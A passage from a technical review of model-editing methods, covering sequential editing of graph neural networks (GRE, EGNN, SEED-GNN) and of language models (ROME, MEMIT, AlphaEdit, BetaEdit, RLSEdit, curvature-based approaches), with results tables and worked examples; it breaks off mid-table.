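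GRE sometimes did more damage than plain descent, as with the GCN on Coauthor-CS and, once the misplaced entries are corrected, GraphSAGE on Reddit, where drawdown was 48.8 points compared with 40.7 for plain descent. GRE and GRE+ also both did worse than plain descent on MLPs for the two Amazon datasets. On Amazon Computers, plain descent lowered the MLP's accuracy by 6.8 points, while GRE and GRE+ each lowered it by almost 19. One possible reason is that projection slows progress on the target, so the edit takes more steps and the stored gradient becomes more outdated.

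For GraphSAGE on ogbn-arxiv, the plain-descent drawdown is reported as 36.7 points, an error that goes back to a table in Liu and colleagues' paper. The accuracies in their other table give 49.3. The error makes GRE look worse than it was, since GRE at 47.1 and GRE+ at 39.7 both improve on 49.3.

Even with GRE+, the GCN classified only half of the Amazon Photo test nodes correctly after one edit, down from 94%. EGNN, which uses no projection, kept accuracy at 92%. Changing which weights an edit can move therefore helped far more than projecting the gradient.

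The two approaches also work together. Jiang and colleagues applied GRE+ to the MLP that EGNN adds and compared the result with plain gradient descent on the same MLP.

| Dataset (GCN with EGNN) | Plain descent: drawdown | Success | GRE+: drawdown | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.42 | 100% | 0.05 | 100% |
| Amazon Photo | 0.76 | 77% | −0.21 | 100% |
| Flickr | 4.90 | 93% | 0.40 | 99% |

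The higher success rate on Amazon Photo may matter more than the lower drawdown, since an edit that fails to correct its target has little value even if it does no harm. With GraphSAGE, drawdown was negative on seven of the eight datasets, though usually by less than a quarter of a point. Plain GRE was again less reliable, and its drawdown on Amazon Photo with the GCN and EGNN was 6.0 points.

Correcting several nodes at once was harder. When Jiang and colleagues tried this on Amazon Photo in the GCN without EGNN, only about half of the corrections succeeded, with either plain gradient descent or GRE+. On Cora, GRE+ raised the success rate from 77% to 97% and reduced drawdown from 7.3 to 2.6 points.

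### Why EGNN and GRE fail over many edits

EGNN performs much worse in sequential editing. For GraphSAGE on ogbn-arxiv, Liu and colleagues report a drawdown of 0.64 points after one edit and up to 20 points in a sequence. Zhong and colleagues made 50 edits in a row and also checked whether earlier corrections still held. After the last edit, accuracy was 15 points below its starting value, and only 36% of the 50 targets had the right prediction.

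GRE+ didn't solve this problem. On Amazon Photo, the GCN's drawdown rose from 44 points for a single edit to as much as 65 in a sequence, and GRE+ was no better than GRE. With EGNN on Coauthor-CS, both methods kept drawdown near zero, while plain gradient descent had a drawdown of over seven points. Jiang and colleagues plot only accuracy and drawdown for these sequences, so it is unclear how many earlier corrections remained in place.

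Zhong and colleagues argue that overfitting to the target, rather than message passing, is the main problem, because each edit trains on a single node until its prediction is right. To test this, they added 100 random training nodes to each editing step and left the graph network's design unchanged. Over 50 edits, average drawdown fell from 63.9 to 4.7 points for a GCN on Amazon Computers and from 59.3 to 7.8 points for GraphSAGE on ogbn-arxiv.

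However, low drawdown can also mean that the edits aren't working. When Zhong and colleagues added training nodes to EGNN's editing steps on Amazon Computers, drawdown was −0.6 points after 10, 25 and 50 edits. This constant value suggests that the model had stopped changing. Averaged over the sequence, the model correctly predicted only 37% of the targets edited so far. Adding training nodes protected the old predictions but didn't preserve earlier corrections or ensure that new edits succeeded.

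### SEED-GNN mixes the target with older data

SEED-GNN, the method that Zhong and colleagues propose, keeps EGNN's frozen graph network and editable MLP but changes the data for each edit:

1. Skip the target if an earlier edit has already corrected it.
2. Build a batch from the target and all earlier targets.
3. Add 25 training nodes from the target's neighbourhood, since these are often right before the edit and wrong after it.
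4. Add 75 random training nodes.
5. Take gradient steps on the whole batch until the new target and all earlier ones are right, or stop after 500 steps.

The table shows GCN results averaged over sequences of 50 edits. Each cell gives the drawdown and the share of all targets so far that the model predicts correctly.

| Dataset | Plain descent | EGNN | SEED-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 21.1; 73% | 10.6; 60% | 3.2; 100% |
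| Amazon Photo | 80.8; 25% | 23.4; 61% | 0.8; 100% |
| Amazon Computers | 63.9; 30% | 22.6; 47% | 1.1; 99% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 58.5; 22% | 13.0; 40% | 6.1; 100% |
| ogbn-products | 42.7; 67% | 30.4; 72% | 8.3; 100% |

These are by far the best sequential results for graph networks among the methods described here, but they require including earlier targets in the batch. Without earlier targets, a GCN on Cora had an average drawdown of only 0.2 points, but just 16% of its targets were right. Correcting all 50 targets at once, without any training nodes, also worked badly. With EGNN on ogbn-products, it corrected every target but lowered accuracy by 55 points.

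SEED-GNN's lower drawdown comes partly from smaller steps. It uses a learning rate of 0.001, a tenth of what EGNN mostly uses. With a rate of 0.01, SEED-GNN's average drawdown for the GCN on ogbn-arxiv was 10.0 points, not much better than EGNN's 13.0, though it still kept nearly all the corrections. The batches therefore seem to explain the high success rate better than the low drawdown.

The mix of data also needs tuning. With 300 training nodes per batch instead of 100, the GCN on ogbn-arxiv kept every correction with an average drawdown of 3.2 points. With 700 nodes, the average share of correct targets fell to 32%. The loss is averaged over the batch, so adding training nodes gives the target less weight, and the 500 steps may run out before its prediction changes. Replacing the neighbours with random training nodes cut the share of correct targets to 26% on the same dataset, for no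 obvious reason, but made almost no difference on Cora.

SEED-GNN is a form of replay that penalizes damage without limiting it. Its advantage over GRE is that it recomputes the training nodes' gradient at every step instead of using a stored one that can become outdated. Damage still accumulated in some runs. On Amazon Photo with GAT, a graph network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, drawdown rose from 0.5 points after ten edits to 19.9 after fifty. The batch also grows with every edit, and after 1,000 edits it would hold ten times as many targets as training nodes. The success rates suggest that each result comes from a single sequence of edits, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies between sequences.

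### Which explanation fits better

The best evidence for Zhong and colleagues' view comes from fine-tuning the whole graph network on SEED-GNN's batches, without an added MLP. On ogbn-products, this cut the GCN's average drawdown from 42.7 to 5.2 points and raised the average share of correct targets from 67% to 99%. For GraphSAGE, drawdown fell from 55.9 to 4.9 points and the share of correct targets rose from 72% to 99%. Message passing was fully active in these edits, so it doesn't rule out harmless editing. On the other datasets, the GCN and GraphSAGE rows for this experiment are identical, which suggests a copying error, so only the ogbn-products figures are safe to use for these two networks.

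This doesn't establish overfitting as the main cause, though, because training on retained nodes would limit the damage whatever its origin. An MLP edited on one node can overfit that node just as easily, yet on ogbn-arxiv it lost 1.9 points while the graph networks lost over 50. Overfitting leads an edit to weights that don't account for other nodes, and message passing makes those weights harm many of them. Fresh training data can compensate for most of the sensitivity that message passing adds, which is more useful for practical editing than knowing the main cause.

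### Proposed uses and later work

Liu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues propose credit risk and fake news as uses for their work, and Zhong and colleagues add loan approval, crime prevention and drug discovery. Their experiments use standard research datasets of papers, products, researchers, images and online posts, and none of the three papers reports an edit to a deployed system.

The test closest to practical use is on YelpChi, a dataset of reviews, 14.5% of which are fraudulent. With four kinds of graph network, SEED-GNN's average drawdown over 50 edits ranged from −7.3 to 5.0 points, and on average, 90% to 94% of the targets edited so far were classified correctly. But the starting accuracies in the YelpChi table are the same as those for Cora, and some drawdowns for other methods are larger than the starting accuracy, which is impossible. Accuracy is also a poor measure for this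 dataset, because a model that labeled every review genuine would score 85.5%. Zhong and colleagues warn against using their method in high-stakes settings without proper evaluation.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use similar terms for different problems. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) estimates how adding or removing a link would change a model's predictions. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, 2026) compares six methods for finding small changes to a graph that would flip a prediction. Both papers concern edits to the graph, whereas model editing corrects the network's prediction on an unchanged graph. *Lifelong Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (Atri, Alaa and Hartvigsen) uses graph networks to edit language models.

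Research on continual learning is closer to SEED-GNN. In *On the Limitation and Experience Replay for GNNs in Continual Learning*, Su, Zou and Wu (2025) study graph networks that learn a series of node-classification tasks, and consider replaying earlier examples to limit forgetting. These networks learn whole tasks rather than single corrections, but the same question arises of which old nodes to keep.

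## How do language-model editors protect stored facts within a layer?

SEED-GNN protects old predictions by training on a hundred old nodes at every editing step. A language model has learned from far more text than an editor can replay at every step. Many editors therefore process a sample of text once, summarise it as a matrix, and calculate each edit from a formula.

Most of these edits correct facts that have gone out of date, such as the host city of the latest Olympic Games, or that were wrong from the start, such as the date of birth in noyb's complaint. A developer might also want to correct unsafe answers, such as when the model helps with a request it should have refused. The formulas are much better suited to short facts about a named subject than to refusals.

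### Keys and values

In each layer of a language model, an attention block gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's numbers separately. For one token, the feed-forward block computes

k = σ(W_in·h) and v = W·k

where h holds the token's numbers as they enter the block, W_in and W are weight matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Editors treat k as a key and v as the value that W stores for it. In a prompt about the Space Needle, the key might identify the tower and the value might carry facts about it, including that it is in Seattle. An edit changes W so that the same key leads to a different value.

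In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested this view on the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 XL. They added noise to the subject's representation in 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the original values in one place at a time. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

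Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) object that the tracing behind this conclusion restored ten consecutive layers at once and credited the effect to the middle one, so it locates recall less precisely than the conclusion suggests. An edit may still work, because it only needs to modify a layer that can change the answer.

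### ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues' editor, ROME (rank-one model editing), starts by choosing a key and a value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME averages the key at the subject's last token over 50 short random prefixes. It then uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "Paris" when that value replaces the block's output at that token. A KL term keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

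The remaining problem is to make W map the new key k\* to the new value v\* without disturbing other facts. Let the columns of K₀ be the preserved keys, which stand in for the retained data. Changing W by Δ moves their outputs by ΔK₀, so ROME solves

minimise over Δ: ‖ΔK₀‖² subject to (W + Δ)k\* = v\*

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Attaching a multiplier to the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

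Δ = r·(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), with r = v\* − Wk\* and C = K₀K₀ᵀ

The residual r is the required change in the output. C measures how large the preserved keys' components are along each direction, and multiplying by its inverse shifts the update towards directions where those components are small.

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between their objectives is that ROME forces the new fact in as an equality, whereas MEMIT also allows some error on the new facts. With the new keys and values in the columns of K₁ and V₁, MEMIT solves

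minimise over Δ: ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = R·K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

A coefficient on the second term sets the balance between storing new facts and preserving old ones. K₀ typically comes from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The formula requires only the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, whose size doesn't depend on the number of facts.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT and reports that the method handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. The paper also notes that each edit works in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

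Both methods limit damage with a penalty, but small amounts of damage add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes using MEMIT to edit up to 2,000 facts, one at a time, in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily. MEMIT lost slightly more than a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did.

### AlphaEdit and the null space

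*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. It allows only updates Δ in the null space of the preserved keys K₀, so that ΔK₀ = 0 and the layer's outputs for those keys do not change.

To enforce the restriction, AlphaEdit finds the directions in which K₀K₀ᵀ is zero and builds a matrix P that keeps only those. Multiplying any update by P makes it harmless to the preserved keys. The editing problem becomes

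minimise over Δ: ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The first term fits the new facts. The second keeps the update small, and the third protects facts from earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of K_p. The solution is again a formula:

ΔP = R·K₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The idea comes from Adam-NSCL, a continual-learning method from 2021. As *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) explains, it computes P from the features of all previous tasks and multiplies the gradient by it at every training step:

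W ← W − a·P·g

AlphaEdit uses the same kind of projector but calculates the whole edit at once.

A null-space update gives stronger protection than GRE because it preserves the output for each key separately, while GRE controls one average loss. GRE's protection also holds only to first order, whereas a null-space update of any size leaves the preserved outputs unchanged because the feed-forward layer is linear in W. But Ikram and colleagues prove, by comparing the null-space restriction with CrispEdit's, that it is stricter than necessary.

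### A worked example

For example, a layer might have one output, weights (2, 0) and one preserved key, (1, 0), for which it outputs 2. For the edit key, (1, 1), it also outputs 2 but should output 5, so the residual is 3.

The smallest update that corrects this is (1.5, 1.5). It gives weights of (3.5, 1.5) and the desired output of 5, but it also moves the preserved output from 2 to 3.5. A null-space update can change only the second weight, because the preserved key uses only the first. The update (0, 3) gives weights of (2, 3), so the edit key's output is 5 and the preserved output stays at 2. (This leaves out AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the update.)

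If the edit key is instead (1, 0.1), it is almost parallel to the preserved key. Its output still has to rise by 3, but the second weight now contributes only a tenth of its value, so the update becomes (0, 30). The preserved output is still exactly 2, but the output for (1, 0.2), a key outside the preserved set, rises from 2 to 8. In general, the less an edit key differs from the preserved keys, the larger the update has to be. If the edit key is parallel to the preserved key, like (2, 0), no null-space update can change its output, so the edit is impossible.

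MEMIT's formula gives the same updates as projection, (0, 3) and (0, 30), for the two possible edits. With one preserved key and two weights, both of MEMIT's error terms can reach zero, so its penalty protects the key as well as projection does. The methods differ only when the preserved keys span every direction, as they do in real models.

### Leakage from approximate null spaces

The 100,000 preserved keys each have far fewer than 100,000 entries, so together they almost certainly use every direction at least slightly. K₀K₀ᵀ then has no zero eigenvalues, and only a zero update leaves every preserved output unchanged. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as empty if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the preserved keys use it, is below 0.01. Adam-NSCL had already used a similar cutoff. According to *LibContinual* (2025), it kept the directions whose singular values were at most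 a certain multiple of the smallest one.

In the example, suppose a second preserved key, (0, 0.05), has an output of 0. The eigenvalue of the second direction is 0.05² = 0.0025, so AlphaEdit treats that direction as empty and makes the update (0, 3). This moves the second preserved key's output to 0.15. For the almost parallel edit key, the update (0, 30) moves it to 1.5. The combined change in the preserved outputs, measured as ‖ΔPK₀‖, can be as large as the square root of the cut-off times the size of the update. With a cut-off of 0.01, that is a tenth of the update's size, so large updates can change the preserved outputs substantially.

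*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured this leakage over 2,000 successive edits to a LLaMA3 model with eight billion weights. With AlphaEdit, the leakage grew throughout and was often larger than with MEMIT, which doesn't use a projection.

BetaEdit modifies AlphaEdit by restoring MEMIT's penalty on changes to the preserved outputs and by recalculating the projector every 1,000 edits to also cover the keys of past edits. Liu and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts that a model is unlikely to give as answers before editing. They made the edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable one.

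| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, 8 billion weights | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

AlphaEdit fails completely on two of the three models, and at 5,000 edits it does much worse on them than MEMIT. BetaEdit keeps working for more edits but still damages the model. After 10,000 BetaEdit edits, LLaMA3 answered 10.2% of unrelated questions correctly, down from 21.8%.

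Removing either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced success after 5,000 edits to zero on LLaMA3, but lowered it by less than one percentage point on GPT-J. The LLaMA3 result raises some doubt about AlphaEdit's fixed projector. Without the recalculation, BetaEdit is essentially MEMIT with that projector added, and it scored zero, while MEMIT scored 87.1%. The penalties may have had different strengths, but the fixed projector doesn't seem to have helped in this test.

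Protecting past edits matters in long sequences. In another test on LLaMA3, the success rate after 2,000 edits was 95.6% with a term like AlphaEdit's ‖ΔPK_p‖² and zero without it. Liu and colleagues prove that such a term keeps the total change in the weights smaller, provided the edits don't conflict. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had already gone further by updating the projector after every edit, so that each new edit also avoids the directions used by earlier ones. Each edit therefore leaves fewer directions for later ones.

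The near-parallel keys of the worked example also occur in practice. ROME and its successors take the key from the subject's last token, which differs between subjects. Liu and colleagues instead took it from the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is", and success on LLaMA3 fell from 96.8% to 54.7% after only 300 edits. Several edits about the same subject could cause the same problem.

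LOKI uses the null space of W itself, which is never empty because W has more columns than rows. Eskandar and colleagues chose it partly to avoid collecting the key statistics, which took them about 56 hours on one GPU for LLaMA3. They prove that any direction the training keys never used lies in the null space of W, assuming that the keys have changed little since training. But this doesn't guarantee that an edit protects stored facts, which would require the converse, that the keys never use any direction in the null space of W. For example, weights of (2, 0) give a preserved key of (1, 0.5) an output of 2. The update (0, 3) is in the null space of W, but it raises that output to 3.5.

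### Replicating AlphaEdit

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of three models, in batches of 100. On LLaMA3, AlphaEdit succeeded 98.9% of the time and MEMIT 65.7%. On GPT-J they were almost equal, at 99.8% and 98.6%. An edit counted as a success if the new answer was more probable than the old one. This test is looser than BetaEdit's, and a model that chose between the two answers at random would score about 50%.

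Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment with the original code and obtained nearly identical scores. On LLaMA3, success was 99.3%. Locality, measured on facts about similar subjects, fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, close to the original paper's 67.9%. AlphaEdit's protection of 100,000 Wikipedia facts evidently doesn't fully extend to these neighbouring facts, whose keys probably resemble the edit keys.

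Suresh and Hariharan couldn't reproduce the quality of the generated text. They found a likely fault in the code that produces it, and replacing that code improved the unedited model's text. The edited models still wrote incoherently, although their success, generality and locality scores all matched the published values. They did not determine the cause. These scores compare the probabilities of given answers, so a model could do well on all three and still write incoherently.

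AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 and two smaller Llama models, but not on Gemma-2 or Phi-3. Only 45% of CounterFact edits succeeded on Gemma-2, which rescales the output of each feed-forward block. AlphaEdit's calculation does not account for this step. The rescaling could explain the failed edits but not damage to preserved facts, because an unchanged output stays the same after rescaling. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit because the unedited model scored close to chance on CounterFact and answered only 2% of ZsRE questions correctly.

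Suresh and Hariharan also continued to 10,000 edits, again in batches of 100. The table shows the CounterFact success rate on their looser test.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, 8 billion weights | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
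| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

At 5,000 edits all four models are at chance, but GPT-J then recovers almost fully. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether this recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. GPT-J's chance-level result at 5,000 edits seems more likely to be the artefact, because AlphaEdit succeeded on 95.9% of 5,000 edits to GPT-J in the BetaEdit experiments, which used a stricter test and smaller batches.

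The damage to LLaMA3 is better established. After 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from over 0.8 to under 0.1, mostly after the first 5,000 edits. Fang and colleagues had stopped at 3,000 edits, before most of this decline.

### Does the projection do the preserving?

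AlphaEdit's formula has both a projection and a penalty on the size of the update, so its good results at 2,000 edits could come from either. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separated their effects on LLaMA3 with about 1,000 CounterFact edits.

Only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the cut-off, so the projector was almost the identity matrix and removed very little from each update. Tests with and without the projection, at many strengths of the size penalty, gave almost overlapping curves for success, generality and locality over most of the range.

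Changing the size penalty had a much larger effect. At a strength of 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. The updates stayed bounded at strengths of 10⁻³ and above. Yang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit is stable mainly because of this penalty.

The worked example shows how this could happen. With a penalty of strength 1, the update for the almost parallel key shrinks from (0, 30) to about (0, 0.3). This protects other keys, but the edit fails because the edit key's output rises only from 2 to 2.03. AlphaEdit still corrects nearly every fact in real models, so the penalty interferes with edits far less there.

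Two results elsewhere in the FisherEdit paper suggest that the projection does improve locality. AlphaEdit with a penalty of 10⁻³ had a locality of 75.0%. A version of FisherEdit with a uniform penalty of the same strength, which seems to differ only in having no projector, had 72.2%. Both had a success rate of 99.9%. The gap of 2.7 points is far larger than the standard deviation of 0.3 across AlphaEdit runs in the same setting.

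The penalty's strength also matters less once it is high enough to keep the updates bounded. At strengths between 10⁻³ and 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on LLaMA3, 1.6 on Qwen2.5 and 0.4 on Olmo-3.

When Yang and colleagues lowered the cut-off so that AlphaEdit protected more directions, locality improved but success and generality fell sharply, apparently because the extra directions carried information that the edits needed. At the default cut-off, AlphaEdit's projector is close to the identity on LLaMA3. This is strong evidence, at least for that model, against the claim in *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that the projection already restricts edits severely.

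FisherEdit drops AlphaEdit's projection and instead limits changes to important weights more strongly, as elastic weight consolidation does. It measures a weight's importance by the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which Yang and colleagues computed on 1,000 MMLU questions. On LLaMA3, FisherEdit's average score was 88.8, compared with 87.7 for standard AlphaEdit and 88.5 for AlphaEdit with its best-tuned penalty. On Qwen2.5, it beat the tuned version by 1.9 points. Preparation took 18 minutes instead of almost 11 hours.

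These gains are modest, and they come at a scale where AlphaEdit already works. Yang and colleagues didn't test the range of 5,000 to 10,000 edits, where AlphaEdit fails on LLaMA3. The BetaEdit results suggest that projecting away from past edits becomes important in that range.

### A soft alternative

If practical null spaces leak anyway, an editor could give up exact preservation and limit the damage with penalties throughout. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, do this with RLSEdit. After t edits, its weights are the solution of

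minimise over W: Σᵢ ‖WKᵢ − Vᵢ‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖WK₀ − V₀‖²

The sum covers every edit so far, W₀ is the original weight matrix, and V₀ contains the original outputs for the preserved keys. A recursive formula updates the solution after each edit without revisiting earlier ones. As μ grows, the penalty on preserved outputs approaches a hard constraint. Giving an edit unlimited weight would enforce it exactly, as ROME does.

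RLSEdit can make edits that a null-space method cannot. In the worked example, the key (2, 0) is parallel to the preserved key and has an output of 4. If the desired output is 5, with μ = 1 and λ = 0, RLSEdit raises the first weight from 2 to 2.4. The edit key's output becomes 4.8, and the preserved key's output rises to 2.4. Whether this is better than making no edit depends on how much the preserved fact matters.

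Wang and colleagues also prove that the total change in the preserved outputs, ‖(W − W₀)K₀‖, is at most the sum of the sizes of all the residuals divided by μ, where each residual is taken just before its edit. This limit is easy to calculate, but it grows with every edit whose residual is not zero. It also covers only the combined change, not each output separately.

They compared RLSEdit with AlphaEdit after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, using the looser test of success and averaging over three runs.

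| Model | Method | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion weights | AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 58.3% | 51.8% |
| | RLSEdit | 89.9% | 72.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | AlphaEdit | 94.1% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| | RLSEdit | 94.5% | 68.6% | 73.4% |

AlphaEdit's 66.8% on Llama-3 is close to the 69.4% in the reproducibility study, which makes the comparison more credible. RLSEdit is clearly better on that model, but on Qwen2.5 the two methods are about equal, and AlphaEdit has slightly better generality and locality. Removing the penalty on weight changes lowered success on Llama-3 from 89.9% to 87.0%, but results on Qwen2.5 were best without it. Even with RLSEdit, only 71% of the first 500 edits to Llama-3 still held after all 10,000 edits.

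### Unsafe answers

Fang and colleagues suggest that null-space projection could improve a model's safety without harming its other abilities, but they leave this to future work. The key-value formulas don't suit refusals well, because the last token of a fact's subject provides a distinctive key, while people can phrase a dangerous request in many ways that share no subject. Taking the key from the end of the prompt would avoid this problem, but edits interfered with each other most at that position in the BetaEdit experiments. ManiEdit does edit longer passages, using keys at distinctive points in the text, but it was tested on knowledge rather than refusals.

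Factual edits can make a model less safe. Suresh and Hariharan tested their edited models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous. LLaMA3 started with the best score and kept it for about 5,000 edits, then fell sharply to the level of the three weaker models. A developer who makes thousands of factual corrections therefore needs to test refusals as well as facts.

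## How can the curvature of the loss guide an edit?

AlphaEdit protects a layer's outputs, even where changing them would barely affect the model's predictions. An editor can instead measure how much each change to the weights would raise the loss on the retained data. The gradient of this loss gives little guidance because it is close to zero after training. When the gradient is this small, curvature often accounts for most of the forgetting, according to *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

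If the gradient is exactly zero, a movement Δ of the weights changes the retained loss by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, with one row and one column per weight. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction.

Suppose a network has two weights, the retained loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the gradient of the target loss is (2, 1). The ordinary gradient step (−0.2, −0.1) lowers the target loss by about 0.5 and raises the retained loss by about 0.20. The step (0, −0.5) lowers the target loss by the same amount to first order but raises the retained loss by only 0.0125. This second step is more than twice as long, so a limit on the distance moved would have favoured the first, more harmful step.

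The best step comes from dividing each entry of the gradient by the curvature for that weight and then scaling the result. It is about (−0.01, −0.48) and raises the retained loss by 0.0120, so leaving the first weight unchanged is nearly as good.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares the two kinds of step on GPT-2, using the Fisher matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian. Both achieved the same target shift in all 30 cases, but the ordinary steps disturbed the probabilities of other tokens about 10.6 times as much, measured by KL divergence. This difference doesn't measure accuracy on retained data.

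### Elastic weight consolidation

For a model with eight billion weights, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal, with one number per weight. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used it in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which trains a network on a new task B after an earlier task A by minimising

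L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

Here θ_A contains the weights after task A, and Fᵢ, a diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix, is an average squared gradient. Near a minimum, the Fisher matrix matches the Hessian, and computing its diagonal requires only first derivatives.

In one experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different order for each task. Ordinary training quickly destroyed performance on the earlier tasks. A penalty that treated all weights equally reduced the damage but restricted the weights too much for the network to learn the next task. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones.

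Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the importance estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained to play the Atari game Breakout. Noise that mostly avoided the important weights did less harm than uniform noise. Noise restricted to directions that the Fisher estimate rated as completely irrelevant should have done no harm, but it did as much as the noise that mostly avoided the important weights. They conclude that their method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

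A diagonal approximation also ignores interactions between weights. Suppose a network outputs w₁ + w₂ for a retained input, the output is initially correct, and the loss is half the squared error. Changing the weights by (1, −1) leaves the loss unchanged, while changing them by (1, 1) raises it by 2. The diagonal approximation predicts an increase of 1 in both cases.

### Models that have not converged

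CrispEdit, Ikram and colleagues' method, retains more of the curvature and replaces the penalty with a constraint. Its simplest version is

minimise L_edit(θ) subject to (θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀) ≤ ε

This approximates a limit on the capability loss only if the gradient of that loss is zero at θ₀. Developers usually stop training a large language model before it converges, and the retained data are only a proxy for the original training data. The gradient may therefore be far from zero.

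Ikram and colleagues avoid this problem with the Bregman divergence, which leaves out the first-order effect of a change in the outputs. With cross-entropy on logits, it is the KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones, so it is never negative, and it is zero at the original weights. Those weights are therefore always a minimum of the divergence, however long the model has trained. To second order, its average over the retained data is

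½ ΔᵀGΔ, where G is the average of JᵀH_out·J

J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and H_out is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The full Hessian has another term, from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights, but that term is zero for the Bregman divergence at θ₀. Yang and colleagues derive FisherEdit's penalty from a similar expansion and then keep only the diagonal.

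Limiting the Bregman divergence instead of the change in loss removes the need for a converged model, because the divergence leaves out the first-order part of that change. For example, suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and an edit lowers that class's lead in logits by 0.1. The loss rises by about 0.0105, but the divergence is about 0.0005. At a minimum of the loss, first-order changes cancel across the retained data. In an unconverged model they may not, so the average loss can rise noticeably while the divergence stays small. GRE's anchor gradient controls this first-order change, so the two constraints could complement each other.

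### Making the curvature matrix small enough to store

G is as large as the Hessian, so CrispEdit uses Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC. This treats each layer separately and approximates its part of G by combining two much smaller matrices:

G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ggᵀ

The vector a holds the layer's inputs, and g holds the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix has 1.6 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and S together have 116 million. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that the gradients should come from answers sampled from the model's own predictions, so the data need no labels. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that the inputs and gradients vary independently.

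The eigenvectors of A are input directions, and those of S are output directions. Each pair gives one way to change the weight matrix, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. For example, a layer might have input eigenvalues of 4 and 0.1, and output eigenvalues of 2 and 0.05:

| | Output eigenvalue 2 | Output eigenvalue 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
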